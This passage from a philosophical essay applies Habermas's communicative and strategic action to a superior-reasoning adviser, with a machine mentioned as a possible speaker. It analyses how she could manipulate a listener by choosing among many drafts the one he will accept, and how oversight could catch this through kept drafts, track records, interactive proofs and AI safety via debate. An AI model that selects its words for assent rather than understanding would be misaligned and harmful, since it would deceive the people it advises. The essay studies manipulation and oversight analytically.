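Plot also quotes Alexander's objection that even strategic speech depends on understanding, because you have to make somebody understand you before you can surprise or stop him by speaking. Habermas had said this in 1981 and regarded it as evidence for his view that strategic speech depends on communicative speech.

Plot's main complaint concerns politics. A candidate for office wants power, and in a democracy she gets it by convincing a majority. Reaching an understanding is both an end and a means for her, so Plot thinks she fits neither of Habermas's categories, communicative and strategic action. He cites the sociologist Hans Joas, who accepts the distinction only as an analytical one, because every social activity has aspects of both. Habermas rejected that reading and insisted that one can classify concrete actions as communicative or strategic.

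Habermas's later definition fits the candidate better than Plot acknowledges. She acts communicatively if she seeks power only by getting voters to accept claims she is prepared to defend. But few candidates do this for a whole campaign, and ten pages about a flood barrier could easily contain an honest paragraph followed by a manipulative one. Joas's version seems more useful than Habermas's for judging a text of that length.

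A more radical critic, the political philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, denies that there are two basic kinds of rational action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks communicative rationality reduces to instrumental rationality. On this view, being understood is a goal like any other, and a speaker chooses her words to achieve it.

Habermas admitted that both kinds of speaker have goals. But he argued that a speaker cannot cause agreement the way an engineer diverts a river, because agreement exists only if another person grants it. This shows that agreement is an unusual goal, but not that people need a separate kind of rationality to pursue it. Someone who wants a friend to forgive her freely can't cause that either, but she may still choose the words of her apology with care.

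The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Habermas's own proof of that dependence also virtually presupposes its conclusion, because he tied Austin's two terms to his own two kinds of action from the start.

Joseph Heath argues that instrumental and strategic action cannot account for the use of language. According to a review in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, he tests Habermas's claim against rational choice theory, the standard social-science model in which people choose the best means to their ends, and confirms the claim.

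A well-known result in game theory helps explain why someone might side with Heath. Suppose sending a message takes no effort and carries no penalty. If listeners ignore speakers, speakers gain nothing by being informative, and if speakers are uninformative, listeners are right to ignore them, so neither side has a reason to change. The players' goals therefore do not by themselves guarantee that speakers will be informative. This does not refute Steinhoff, because many such games also have stable outcomes in which people speak informatively and listen.

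We can judge the adviser without settling this dispute. If Steinhoff is right, everyone who speaks is choosing means to an end, so calling her strategic puts her in the same class as the baker. Her critics would then have to accuse her of something more specific, such as deception. If Heath is right, the difference between communicative and strategic speech is in how a speaker gets the listener to agree. On either view, being able to predict that agreement does not make her strategic.

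### Foreseeing a yes

A teacher shows her class that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Every odd number is twice some whole number plus one, so the sum is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. She has taught this proof for twenty years and knows before she starts that the girl in the front row will be convinced.

A teacher who shows a pupil a proof and predicts that the pupil will accept it isn't manipulating her. The prediction rests on the pupil's ability to see that the proof works, and if the teacher had written a broken proof on the board, she would have expected a puzzled look. The teacher also has to make predictions to explain anything, since she wouldn't know where to begin without some idea of which steps her pupils could follow. Foreseeing agreement is therefore compatible with communicative action, so the premise that rules this out is false as it stands.

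Its defenders could argue more persuasively that the adviser uses her prediction of the baker's reply to choose her words, and that with enough skill she could get him to agree to anything. Habermas gives this argument some support. He wrote that illocutionary success is never at the disposal of one participant, since it depends on the autonomous agreement of someone who can answer for himself. If the adviser could get the baker to agree to a bad barrier as readily as a good one, his agreement would be at her disposal in this sense.

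But the teacher also chooses her words based on what she foresees. To tell the two cases apart, we have to ask what each speaker is trying to predict.

### A thousand drafts

Suppose the adviser writes 1,000 drafts of her ten pages. For each draft, she predicts whether the baker would vote yes after reading it and how many of twenty questions about the plan he would answer correctly. The questions cover what he would pay, what would happen to the farms and where her case is weakest. She could choose by understanding and send the draft with the highest predicted score. Or she could choose by assent: discard the drafts after which she predicts he would vote no, then send the highest-scoring of the rest.

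If the baker would accept the draft he would understand best, both rules select that draft. Suppose it is draft 412, with nineteen correct answers and a yes. He receives the same ten pages whichever rule she used, so he cannot tell which one it was, however carefully he reads them.

The two rules select different drafts only if understanding the plan would lead him to vote no. Suppose he would reject draft 412 because it makes clear how deep the water would stand on his cousin's fields. An adviser who chooses by understanding sends it anyway and loses his vote. An adviser who chooses by assent sends draft 733, which mentions the farms once, in the middle of a long sentence about insurance. He would then answer fourteen questions correctly and vote yes, and every sentence he read may be true. An adviser makes the same choice on a smaller scale by wording page seven so that he never thinks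 of his objection about the street.

In practice, the adviser would predict probabilities, so the rules can lead her to different drafts even if the baker would probably agree with the clearest one. If she only wants the highest chance of a yes, she will choose a draft that he understands less well to raise that chance from 90 to 95 per cent.

Sending draft 733 is strategic by Habermas's later criteria. The adviser and the baker do not accept the barrier for the same reasons, because she favours it despite knowing what it will do to the farms, while he favours it partly because he has not taken this in. She also could not count on his vote if she told him why she chose that draft.

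The case is less clear if the adviser chooses whichever draft the baker is most likely to accept, and that happens to be draft 412. The baker's agreement seems sound, because he understood the plan and could have refused it. The fault lies with the adviser, because she would have misled him if she had needed to, and he has no assurance that she won't next time.

Choosing a draft because the listener will agree to it becomes more dangerous as the number of drafts grows. Suppose the barrier is a bad plan, and any single draft has a 1 per cent chance of getting the baker to accept the plan. If the adviser can write a thousand drafts and predict his response to each, the chance that at least one will work is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, if the chances are independent. They would not be fully independent, because the same facts would put him off in many of the drafts, but a large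 enough search could still find one that persuades him.

He would then accept good plans and bad ones almost equally often. The adviser would therefore have very little truth-sensitivity, which is how much more often a speaker convinces a listener of true claims than of false ones. If she instead chooses the draft he will understand best, searching through more drafts increases her truth-sensitivity, because the clearest draft also best reveals the faults of a bad plan.

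That is true only if her twenty questions cover those faults. If she asks only about the river and not the farms, draft 733 might get the top score for clarity. An adviser could write such questions deliberately to manipulate the listener, or unknowingly because she has deceived herself.

### Three marks of good faith

Habermas's essays on communicative action do not discuss speakers who choose among drafts by predicting a listener's response. But his definitions suggest three marks of good faith in such a speaker:

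1. She can declare her aim, and how she is pursuing it, without defeating it.
2. She would withdraw a reason if someone showed it to be bad.
3. She treats a refusal as a possible correction.

An adviser who picked the clearest of a thousand drafts could say so at the top of page one, and the baker would read on as before. She could also say openly that she hopes he will vote yes. But she could hardly tell him that she had hidden the farms in a sentence about insurance because he would otherwise vote no. Most manipulators can safely admit that they want a yes, so a speaker acting in good faith must be able to disclose her method as well as her goal.

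Some harmless speakers would fail this test. A friend who announces that she is about to console you may spoil the consolation. So the test should apply only to how a speaker gets someone to accept a disputed claim. Some strategic speakers would pass it, including the bank robber, who needs the teller to know exactly what he is doing.

The robber lacks the second mark because he obtains compliance with a revolver and offers no justification that he could withdraw. A lobbyist also lacks it if he would always replace a refuted figure with a new one for the same conclusion. An honest adviser may also keep her conclusion after losing a reason, if her other reasons are strong enough to support it. But if she would keep it after losing all of them, they were not why she held it.

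Willingness to withdraw a bad reason also helps to identify self-deception, though a speaker's behaviour is better evidence of that willingness than her promise. An adviser defending her life's work will sincerely promise to give up any bad reason, and will then find every objection unconvincing.

The mark concerning refusals has to allow for differences between listeners. If the girl in the front row rejects the proof, the teacher will not doubt that two odd numbers make an even one. She may wonder whether she skipped a step or wrote a minus instead of a plus, and nobody could reasonably ask more of her. A speaker should doubt her own claim more when the listener is more likely to know something she doesn't. The baker probably does, because the decision about the barrier depends partly on what he and his family can live with. If the adviser is acting in bad faith, she will treat his refusal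 only as a sign that she misjudged him, and will revise her picture of him but not the plan.

An adviser who predicts well enough will seldom be surprised by a refusal. She will have predicted weeks earlier that the baker would refuse draft 412. If she then discards the draft, he never gets to refuse, and nobody else learns that he would have. The mark must therefore cover predicted refusals as well as spoken ones. Before she moves on to another draft, she should work out why he would refuse. If his reason is good, she should change the plan, or at least state the objection plainly in the pages she sends. She should also ask him for his reason, because she may have guessed it wrongly.

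### What the baker could observe

None of these marks is visible in the ten pages. The baker can ask the adviser how she chose the draft, but a dishonest adviser will give the same answer as an honest one.

He can learn more from how she behaves afterwards, and he could look for the same behaviour in a speaker whose capacity for sincerity is in doubt, such as a machine. If she corrects page six after a resident finds the doubtful assumption about rainfall, that is some evidence of good faith. It is better evidence if she makes the correction before anyone else notices the problem, or if it loses her votes, because a manipulator would also drop a reason that had become embarrassing. When he tells her no, he can check whether her next version changes the plan or only the wording. A single exchange is weak evidence, since an adviser who can predict him can also predict which concessions will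 impress him, but a long record of concessions against her own interests would be harder to fake.

He cannot see how she dealt with the refusals she predicted. To check that, someone would need the drafts she discarded and her predictions about them. The town could require her to keep both, and it could pay a second adviser to compare the discarded drafts with the one she sent. She could still falsify the predictions or destroy the most damaging drafts. But if draft 412 has survived, the residents can read what she wrote in it about the farms before they vote, and see whether it changes their minds.

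## Teachers, doctors and psychoanalysts as unequal speakers

The adviser's discarded drafts would be an unusual safeguard, since people ordinarily talk across wide gaps in knowledge without keeping any such record, and mostly see nothing wrong with it. Children learn arithmetic from adults, and patients follow doctors whose reasoning they could not reproduce. Habermas and his readers discussed several relationships of this kind, and whatever makes them acceptable might also make the adviser's relationship with the baker acceptable. But the baker will never reason as well as the adviser, while pupils usually grow up.

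### Teaching

Habermas's conditions for argument would not suit a primary school lesson. A seven-year-old does not have the same chance as her teacher to choose the topic or give instructions, and she would learn little if she did. Blake (1995), in *Ideal Speech Conditions, Modern Discourse and Education*, argues that people who apply the conditions to lessons misunderstand their scope. The conditions matter only where people are engaged in discourse, and a teacher can avoid manipulating her pupils without engaging in discourse with them. A teacher who explains what a remainder is isn't defending a disputed claim, but she still acts communicatively if she relies on the children understanding what she says and answers a child who asks why.

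Even when a lesson takes the form of discourse, Blake thinks a classroom is the wrong place to demand ideal speech conditions. He thinks these conditions belong in what he calls discourse institutions, at the "epistemic centre of modernity". Universities are the obvious example, and Blake draws conclusions about how schools should relate to higher education.

If he is right, a teacher may ask her pupils to accept much of what she teaches on trust, because people able to challenge it have already done so. Mathematicians, for example, have had every opportunity to challenge the proof about odd numbers.

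This permission has limits. A history teacher who presents a contested account of her country's wars as settled is relying on tests that never took place, and her pupils can't easily notice. Blake also insists that education can make schoolchildren, students or adults autonomous only if they have access to discourse institutions. The girl in the front row can later study mathematics and look for a flaw in the proof herself. A school would fail her by this standard if it taught her sound mathematics but kept her out of every place where people dispute mathematics.

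Part of the adviser's ten pages is teaching in Blake's sense. Hydrologists have already tested the idea of a hundred-year flood, and the baker can learn it from her as he would from a schoolbook. But no institution has settled whether this town should put its floodwater on those farms. The residents disagree and have to decide it themselves, and (D) requires their agreement as participants in discourse. Blake's argument therefore helps defend the adviser against the charge of manipulation, but it does not make the vote legitimate.

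### Two medical consultations

A doctor's position is closer to the adviser's, because the patient has to make a decision and live with the result. Liv Tveit Walseth and colleagues studied twelve general practice consultations about changing patients' habits, and interviewed the doctors and patients afterwards. In 2011 they published a close analysis of two consultations that contrasted sharply. *Communicative Action and Practical Discourse to Empower Patients in Healthcare-Related Decision Making* (Napiwodzka, 2021) retells both and interprets them using Habermas's theory.

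One patient was an obese man in his forties with high blood pressure. At his fourth consultation, he saw a fairly inexperienced doctor standing in for his regular one. He said he had taken a course and lost weight, then gained it back. While the doctor measured his height, weight and waist, he talked about eating cookies as a child and exercising little because of his asthma, and about his fear of dying early like his grandfather. The doctor recommended follow-up appointments, a food diary and more activity.

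The other patient was an overweight woman in her thirties who had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Her home life was very stressful, and she needed a job that her health would allow. Her doctor was experienced and seeing her for the fourth time. The doctor kept summing up what she had heard and offering an interpretation, such as "it must be frustrating". The patient typically confirmed it and added something new.

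The researchers broke both conversations down into speech acts and counted them:

| | Man with high blood pressure | Woman with fibromyalgia |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 34 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Speech acts by the doctor | 34 | 50 |
| Speech acts by the patient | 18 | 37 |
| Patient's share of all speech acts | 35 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Times the doctor explored or supported what the patient said about his or her life | 3 | 17 |

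Both doctors knew far more medicine than their patients and spoke more often. The woman's doctor made more speech acts than the man's doctor, in two thirds of the time. The conversations differed modestly in how equally doctor and patient shared the talking, but greatly in how the doctors responded to what they heard. When the man brought up his own life, his doctor changed the subject four times, interrupted twice and gave general advice four times, including that lifestyle changes have to suit the individual.

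The man also mentioned that he had suspected a blood clot the year before and could still feel something in his leg. The doctor did not respond. Although the doctor was the medical expert, only the patient could have reported this possible symptom. A weaker speaker can thus contribute even on factual questions, which is easy to forget if one assumes that doctors supply the facts and patients only the values.

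The woman and her doctor decided that she would start physiotherapy, continue her work training, come back for another appointment, and not increase her physical activity. A doctor who looked only at her weight would probably have told her to exercise more. The man left thinking that his doctor had treated him as a stereotype and given him advice too general to use.

Walseth and colleagues chose these two consultations because they contrasted, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common either kind is. The doctors also differed in experience, and one was a substitute, so we can't tell why they behaved as they did. The counts also don't show that the woman's health improved. But a single good consultation is enough to refute the claim that a large gap in knowledge prevents a doctor from taking up what a patient says.

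Napiwodzka regards the man's consultation as an extreme case of strategic action, because his doctor was not trying to reach agreement and seemed to have his plan ready before the patient spoke. That is too harsh by Habermas's later definition. The doctor hid nothing, made no threats, and gave advice that the man was free to reject, but he was not prepared to let the patient's answers change the plan. An inattentive speaker can ruin a discussion without pursuing a strategy, and a theory that classes him as acting either communicatively or strategically will tend to misdescribe him.

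### The competence gap

Napiwodzka calls the gap between doctors and patients a "competence gap", but much of what she includes in it has little to do with knowledge. Medical language is hard to translate into everyday words. The doctor controls the rules of the conversation and works in an institution that supports her authority. Time pressure and serious illness widen the gap, and the age and sex of both people and the presence of a relative also affect it. Several of these factors are easier to change than a patient's understanding of biochemistry. For example, a clinic can book longer appointments or invite patients to bring someone with them.

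Napiwodzka does not think the gap between doctors and patients rules out discourse. She argues that people communicate because they differ in what they know and value, and that they can learn to communicate better. To address the gap that remains, she recommends further kinds of discourse that Habermas described. In explicative discourse, the parties clarify what their words mean before they argue about whether a claim is right. In therapeutic discourse, one person helps another with self-reflection. Habermas also had in mind an open-ended exchange like a free university seminar, which Napiwodzka thinks could stop doctors and patients from guessing at each other's motives.

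Napiwodzka says that patients can question their doctors' factual claims by asking for explanations. This is valuable, but weaker than testing the claims. A patient who asks what "hypertensive" means learns what the doctor is claiming, but still cannot find out whether the reading was accurate or the recommended drug works. Napiwodzka adds that doctors have no personal interest in the claims they make, since they act for the patient. Gross's example of doctors whose prescribing reflects drug companies' promotions shows that this is not always true.

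She is more convincing when she says that the people in a consultation have a common interest. They are all supposed to want what is good for the patient, so they can concentrate on working out what that is. Walseth and colleagues suggest asking the patient what is practically possible for her, what is good for her to do, and what is right for her to do. The flood barrier case is harder, because the farmers and the shopkeepers want different things and the adviser cannot serve them all as a doctor serves one patient.

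Walseth concluded that doctors cannot adopt Habermas's theory unchanged. *Change through ethical dialogue* (2012), the doctoral thesis that includes this research, finds the theory highly relevant to general practice but objects to its demand that the partners be on an equal footing. The thesis proposes that the doctor should lead the conversation, provided that the patient has given her a mandate to do so and that she is willing to learn from him and change her mind when he raises a relevant argument.

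The conditions have to be met together. A patient can give a mandate to a doctor who then ignores him, as seems to have happened to the man with high blood pressure. A mandate may also be less voluntary than it looks. Abildsnes, Walseth and colleagues (2012) point out in *Power and powerlessness* that the doctor holds resources the patient needs, and that this power may benefit or harm him. A patient who needs a sick note signed has a reason to agree with his doctor that has nothing to do with her arguments.

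### The analyst and the patient

The gap is stranger in psychoanalysis, because the analyst claims to understand something about the patient that the patient does not. Habermas still made psychoanalysis his model of how knowledge can set people free. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), he argued that different kinds of inquiry serve different human interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he connected natural science with an interest in technical control, and the study of history and culture with an interest in reaching understanding. Critical self-reflection serves an interest in emancipation, and he took psychoanalysis to be a developed form of it. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* quotes him calling psychoanalysis a science of "methodical self-reflection".

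Habermas describes the treatment roughly as follows. A woman repeatedly breaks off friendships and cannot say why. From her dreams, her slips of the tongue and the gaps in what she tells him, the analyst works out a story that would explain it, perhaps about a loss in early childhood, and offers it to her when she may be able to use it. She confirms the story if she comes to recognize it as her own and can continue telling her life with the missing part restored. Unlike an engineer's claim about a bridge, which can be tested by loading the bridge, an analyst's interpretation, on Habermas's account, holds for the analyst only once the patient has accepted it as knowledge about herself.

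The analyst has the training and the theory, but the patient, though the weaker party, has the last word on whether he is right about her. Therapeutic discourse begins between people who cannot yet argue as equals about the patient's life, because she is hiding part of it from herself. It succeeds when she no longer needs the analyst to tell her what she means. She can reach that point without becoming an analyst herself.

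An analyst can explain away a patient's rejection of his interpretation. If he takes her "yes" as confirmation and her "no" as resistance, he can treat either answer as support. Sigmund Freud knew this objection and replied that neither answer settled whether the interpretation was correct. He looked for indirect confirmation, such as new memories that fitted it. Habermas likewise held that only the further course of the patient's self-reflection could confirm or refute an interpretation.

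The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued against Habermas in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that patients have no such privileged authority over interpretations, and that analysts may produce the evidence by suggestion. A patient who trusts and admires her analyst may produce the memories he expects. In the terms used for the adviser, her acceptance confirms his story only if he has some truth-sensitivity, and nothing in the consulting room guarantees that he does. Other people's recollections of her childhood could provide some evidence, and so could a comparison with patients who heard different interpretations, but relying on either would mean that she no longer had final authority over the interpretation.

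Habermas's model is therefore right that the patient's agreement is the one that matters, since an interpretation she never accepts cannot free her from anything. But the model treats her agreement as stronger proof than it is, because she may accept an interpretation that is false.

### Who appoints the analyst

Habermas wanted to apply the psychoanalytic model to whole societies. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* compares the critical theorist's relation to a disordered society with the analyst's relation to a patient. For example, people may defend customs that harm them because they have forgotten how those customs arose, and a theorist could help them remember.

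This brought him into conflict with Hans-Georg Gadamer, the leading German philosopher of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Gadamer held that everyone interprets from within a tradition. He compared language to a game in which nobody stands above the other players and each takes a turn at interpreting. Habermas criticized Gadamer's hermeneutics in 1967. He thought a tradition might pass on relations of power as well as wisdom, and that its members might need a theory to see this.

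Gadamer replied that an analyst has authority only over patients, who know they are ill and have come to him for treatment. If he interprets his friends' remarks over dinner as symptoms, he spoils the conversation, because they were talking to him as a friend. A theorist who treats his fellow citizens as patients does the same on a larger scale. They have not asked him for treatment, and those who disagree with him about politics may simply have a different opinion.

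Habermas derived his ideals from a specialized theory of communication. In *The Habermas-Gadamer Debate*, Mendelson asks whether a critic who does this, instead of drawing on traditions people already live by, will struggle more to find listeners. A theorist's reasoning may move further from the people it was supposed to help as it becomes more powerful.

Habermas answered in a long introduction to the 1971 edition of *Theory and Practice*. In a passage that the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy quotes, Habermas gives critical theory the task of naming its addressees, the people who can use it to gain enlightenment about themselves. He admitted that those who enlighten others unavoidably claim some superiority over them, but he called this superiority fictitious and in need of correction, because "in a process of enlightenment there can only be participants".

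He supported the slogan by separating three activities that revolutionary parties had treated as one. Researchers test a theory in scientific discussion. Groups of people test it by finding out whether they recognize their own situation in it. The third activity is making decisions about political struggle, which no theory can justify on behalf of the people who would bear the risks. Those people have to discuss the decisions among themselves and agree to them.

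This reply seems to meet Gadamer's objection as far as political decisions are concerned, because a theorist who may not decide for others has not made himself their doctor. It is less complete about how people recognize their own situation, because Habermas gives no rule for distinguishing a refusal that refutes the theory from one that the theory can explain away. If the adviser told the baker that his worry about his cousin's fields was really a fear of change, she would be treating a reason as a symptom. He could only repeat the reason, and she could treat the repetition as a symptom too.

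### The designer and the designed person

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas described a relationship in which the weaker party never gets to reply. He imagined parents who choose some of their child's genes to give her a talent or trait they prefer. He based his objection on a comparison with upbringing.

Parents who push a daughter towards music also impose their wishes on someone who did not ask for them. But they do it largely by talking to her, with praise, instructions and reasons, and she can talk back. She may give up the violin at sixteen, and at thirty she may tell her parents that their ambition spoiled her childhood and decide for herself which of their wishes to keep. Habermas thought that a grown child can make up for the earlier inequality in this way.

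A daughter whose parents chose genes for musical talent can say all the same things to them, but according to Habermas she cannot revise what they did, because they carried out their intention through her genes rather than through conversation with her. He feared that she might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He made an exception for preventing severe disease, where parents and doctors can reasonably presume that the future person would consent.

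The contrast between upbringing and genetic design is less sharp than Habermas needs it to be. People cannot change which first language their parents taught them or undo the hours they spent practising at the age of five, while a daughter designed to have a talent can leave it unused. People who inherit their genes by chance cannot change them either, though Habermas would answer that chance, unlike a parent, had no intentions for them. Upbringing and design seem to differ by degree in how much the child can later undo.

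Still, the example shows why a right to reply may be worth little. The designed daughter can object and be heard, and her parents may be truly sorry, but no one can undo the decision she objects to. An adviser who has only written ten pages has done nothing comparable to the baker. The adviser would come closer if she had taught everyone in the town since infancy and so shaped the standards by which they judge her arguments.

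### When the gap never closes

Most pupils never catch up with their mathematics teachers. The girl in the front row may become a plumber and forget her algebra, yet during the lesson she could see for herself why the sum was even. She caught up with her teacher on that one claim, though not on many others. The usual defence of teaching is that pupils will understand when they are older, but the adviser cannot say this to the baker about claims he could never grasp.

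He may still be able to answer back. The woman with fibromyalgia does not need to understand muscles to report, a few weeks later, that the physiotherapy has made her pain worse. Her report would be useful to a doctor of any ability, because it is evidence the doctor would not otherwise have. But people can answer this way only when they have a result to report and somebody can still change the decision. Neither is likely to be true of the flood barrier. If the town reviewed it after ten years, the chance that a hundred-year flood had tested it by then would be only about 10 per cent, and the residents would already have paid for much of the concrete.

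This is a reason to decide in smaller steps when the arguments for a decision are hard to judge. The town could raise the existing banks before committing to a barrier, or pay the farmers for a trial flooding of one field. Such steps may cost more than the adviser's plan, but they would give the baker and the farmers something they could judge without following her argument.

Outside checks also work when the gap between two people is permanent. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and colleagues can question an analyst about his methods. These checks are weaker if the stronger reasoner outclasses everybody. Hydrologists could still verify the adviser's river data, compare her past forecasts with what happened and find out who pays her, but they could not test her hardest arguments. How far the baker may rely on what they tell him is a question about trust in testimony.

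The patient's mandate depends least on reasoning power. She can leave a doctor or an analyst without refuting anything he said, because she only has to know that she no longer wants his help. This makes Gadamer's objection stronger when the gap in reasoning is permanent, since people who cannot check a superior reasoner's claims have more need to decide whether she may advise them at all. The mandate protects them only if they can withdraw it in practice. A patient with one doctor in the district may have nowhere else to go, and a town that has let its adviser run the pumps for twenty years may no longer know how to run them. The adviser could also talk the residents out of dismissing her. They would be better protected if her appointment ended on a fixed date unless they renewed it, and if someone else made the case for renewal.

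## Being convinced by an argument one could not have produced

Hydrologists can tell the baker that the adviser's river data are sound, but if he votes yes on their word, he has judged the hydrologists rather than her argument. According to the case for impossibility, his yes then does not count, because a listener has to judge the reasons for a claim, and the baker cannot do so when the adviser reasons so much better than he does. Both premises treat judging reasons as something a listener either does or doesn't do, but there are several ways to do it.

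Suppose four residents read the ten pages and vote for the barrier. A retired engineer could have worked out the whole case herself in a few months. A baker couldn't have, but he follows every step. A librarian gets lost on page three, so she looks for a way to test whether the adviser knows what she claims to know. A bus driver has no time to work through the argument or test the adviser, and votes yes because he trusts the adviser.

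Habermas requires listeners to know what makes a claim acceptable. In the strict version of this requirement, speaker and listener share the same reasons, while a looser version lets the listener rely on the speaker's guarantee that she could give reasons. The engineer's yes meets the strict version because it rests on her own reasoning. It is harder to say which version the other three residents meet.

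### Finding an argument and following it

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take more than twenty divisions. Someone told that they are 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication, and then has as good a reason to believe it as the person who found it. Nearly everyone who accepts a theorem is in this position. A listener can therefore judge an argument without being able to produce it, and the baker can meet the strict version of Habermas's demand without matching the engineer.

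A reader can reliably judge every step of an argument correctly only if the argument is short. Suppose a ten-page argument has 500 steps, about one per line, and he judges each step correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. If his mistakes are independent, his chance of judging all 500 correctly is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, he would have to average no more than about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

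If the argument contains one bad step, he will very probably notice it, so the 92 per cent figure is not his chance of accepting a bad plan. But on average he will also object to two or three sound steps, and he won't know which of his objections is correct. He can reread the pages or ask a neighbour to check them, though they may well both fall for the same tempting mistake. So when he says he has followed a long argument, he is partly saying that he trusts his own attention. Even with perfect attention, he could still be misled by a selective choice of true statements and valid steps.

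### Trusting a speaker one cannot check

The bus driver accepts the claim because of who makes it, which is deference. In *Epistemic dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) explains that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs but could not do so for all of them, because the world is too large and one person's time and intellect are too limited.

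Experts also rely on trust. Hardwig's best-known example is a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. If agreement based on trust were worthless, none of the 99 would be entitled to believe their own article. Hardwig concluded that deferring to an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself.

Almassi accepts that people depend on experts in this way but says they still have evidence. He seems to be right, because a reliable speaker's word is evidence, and one can estimate its strength. Suppose half of all plans like the barrier are good, and the adviser recommends 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. If she recommends a plan, the driver can be 75 per cent confident that it is good, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If she were equally likely to recommend good and bad plans, her recommendation would give him no evidence.

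The driver therefore needs to find out how reliable she is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in a 2001 article on how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- what people qualified to assess the experts think of them, including their credentials
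- the experts' interests and biases
- how often each expert has been right before

Someone who cannot follow a dispute may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other runs out of replies. But the first may only be a better debater, and everyone runs out of replies when arguing with the adviser. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than one would expect from their number because, as Goldman pointed out, a guru's followers add no support to his claims if they would believe whatever he told them. This is a good reason to agree with Dellsén, who argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts in particular should follow the Enlightenment ideal of judging the evidence for themselves.

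Past success is the most useful evidence about a speaker who outclasses every other expert, because the driver can check it without an expert's help. Goldman observed that people who know no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted. The adviser could forecast the river's level at the bridge every Monday for a year, and the driver could check each forecast against the gauge. A good record would show that she understands the river in ordinary weeks. It would be weaker evidence that she is right about a hundred-year flood, and no evidence that she is right about what the town owes the farmers.

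If the driver has such a record, he meets the looser version of Habermas's demand, because he has grounds for believing that the adviser could justify her claim. He doesn't meet the strict version. Willard, a scholar of argument at the University of Louisville, sees a dilemma in deferring to authorities. It is presumptively rational, but it forecloses debate, and demanding that individuals master complex fields for themselves is no solution. The driver can question the adviser's record but has nothing to say about page six. This leaves open whether a law can be legitimate if most voters are in his position.

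### Testing a speaker one cannot follow

The librarian wants to test the adviser on the claim itself, not only on her past forecasts. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can sometimes do this with a method called an interactive proof. A standard example comes from Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson.

Suppose the town has plans of two drainage networks, each with forty numbered junctions and pipes between them. The adviser claims that the layouts really differ, so that no renumbering of the junctions would turn one plan into the other. Mathematicians call such networks graphs, and her claim is that the two are not isomorphic. There are 40 × 39 × 38 × … × 1 ways to renumber the junctions, a number with 48 digits, so the librarian can't try them all. Instead, she does the following:

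1. She tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two plans.
2. She renumbers its junctions at random, redraws it and shows the adviser only the new drawing.
3. She asks the adviser which plan the drawing came from.

If the layouts differ, an adviser able to compare them will answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the drawing could equally have come from either plan, so even the best reasoner can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance that a false claim passes twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

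The librarian now has excellent grounds for believing that the networks differ, and she has judged those grounds herself. But she hasn't learned why they differ. The adviser may have noticed that one network has three loops of five pipes and the other only two, and the librarian can't learn this from the adviser's answers.

Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands, because someone who cannot follow a speaker's reasons may still be able to judge another good reason for the same claim. The librarian and the adviser believe the claim for different reasons, so she does not meet the strict version of Habermas's demand. She more than meets the looser version, because she has tested the adviser's guarantee instead of merely believing it. Her confidence also doesn't depend on the adviser's honesty, so she is closer to the baker than to the driver.

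The test works only if the adviser cannot predict the librarian's choices, so she needs to make them with a real coin. If she picked the plans in her head and the adviser could guess her choice 70 per cent of the time, a false claim would survive twenty rounds about once in 1,250 attempts. More seriously, she needs a question whose answer she already knows and which the adviser can reliably get right only if the disputed claim is true. Nobody has such a question for the claim that the town should build the barrier.

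### Two strong speakers and a weaker judge

When a listener cannot set such a test, a second strong speaker might check the first one's argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that reason better than they do. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this zero-sum game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

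One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then divides that half, and Bob chooses again. After twenty divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only had to add, subtract and test one number, although Alice's claim covered about a million numbers.

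An opponent could help the baker with his 500 steps in the same way. If she says step 317 is the first mistake, he has to judge only that step, and he will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. He may not even need to understand the words in it. Irving and colleagues give an example from an abstract branch of mathematics, with the premises that forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A reader who knows none of these terms can still see that the functor in question must be unique. So a listener who lacks a concept can sometimes check an inference that uses it, though he has to take on trust any premise that both speakers accept. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

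In theory, adding an opponent lets a judge settle many more questions. Let H be the judge's verdict on what he has seen. Alone, he can settle a question *q* only if H(*q*) is right. With one speaker, he can also settle questions for which some evidence *x* would rightly convince him, written ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*). With two, he can settle those for which the first speaker has a statement *x* that still convinces him after any reply *y* from the second, written ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further exchange extends the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough rounds an efficient judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

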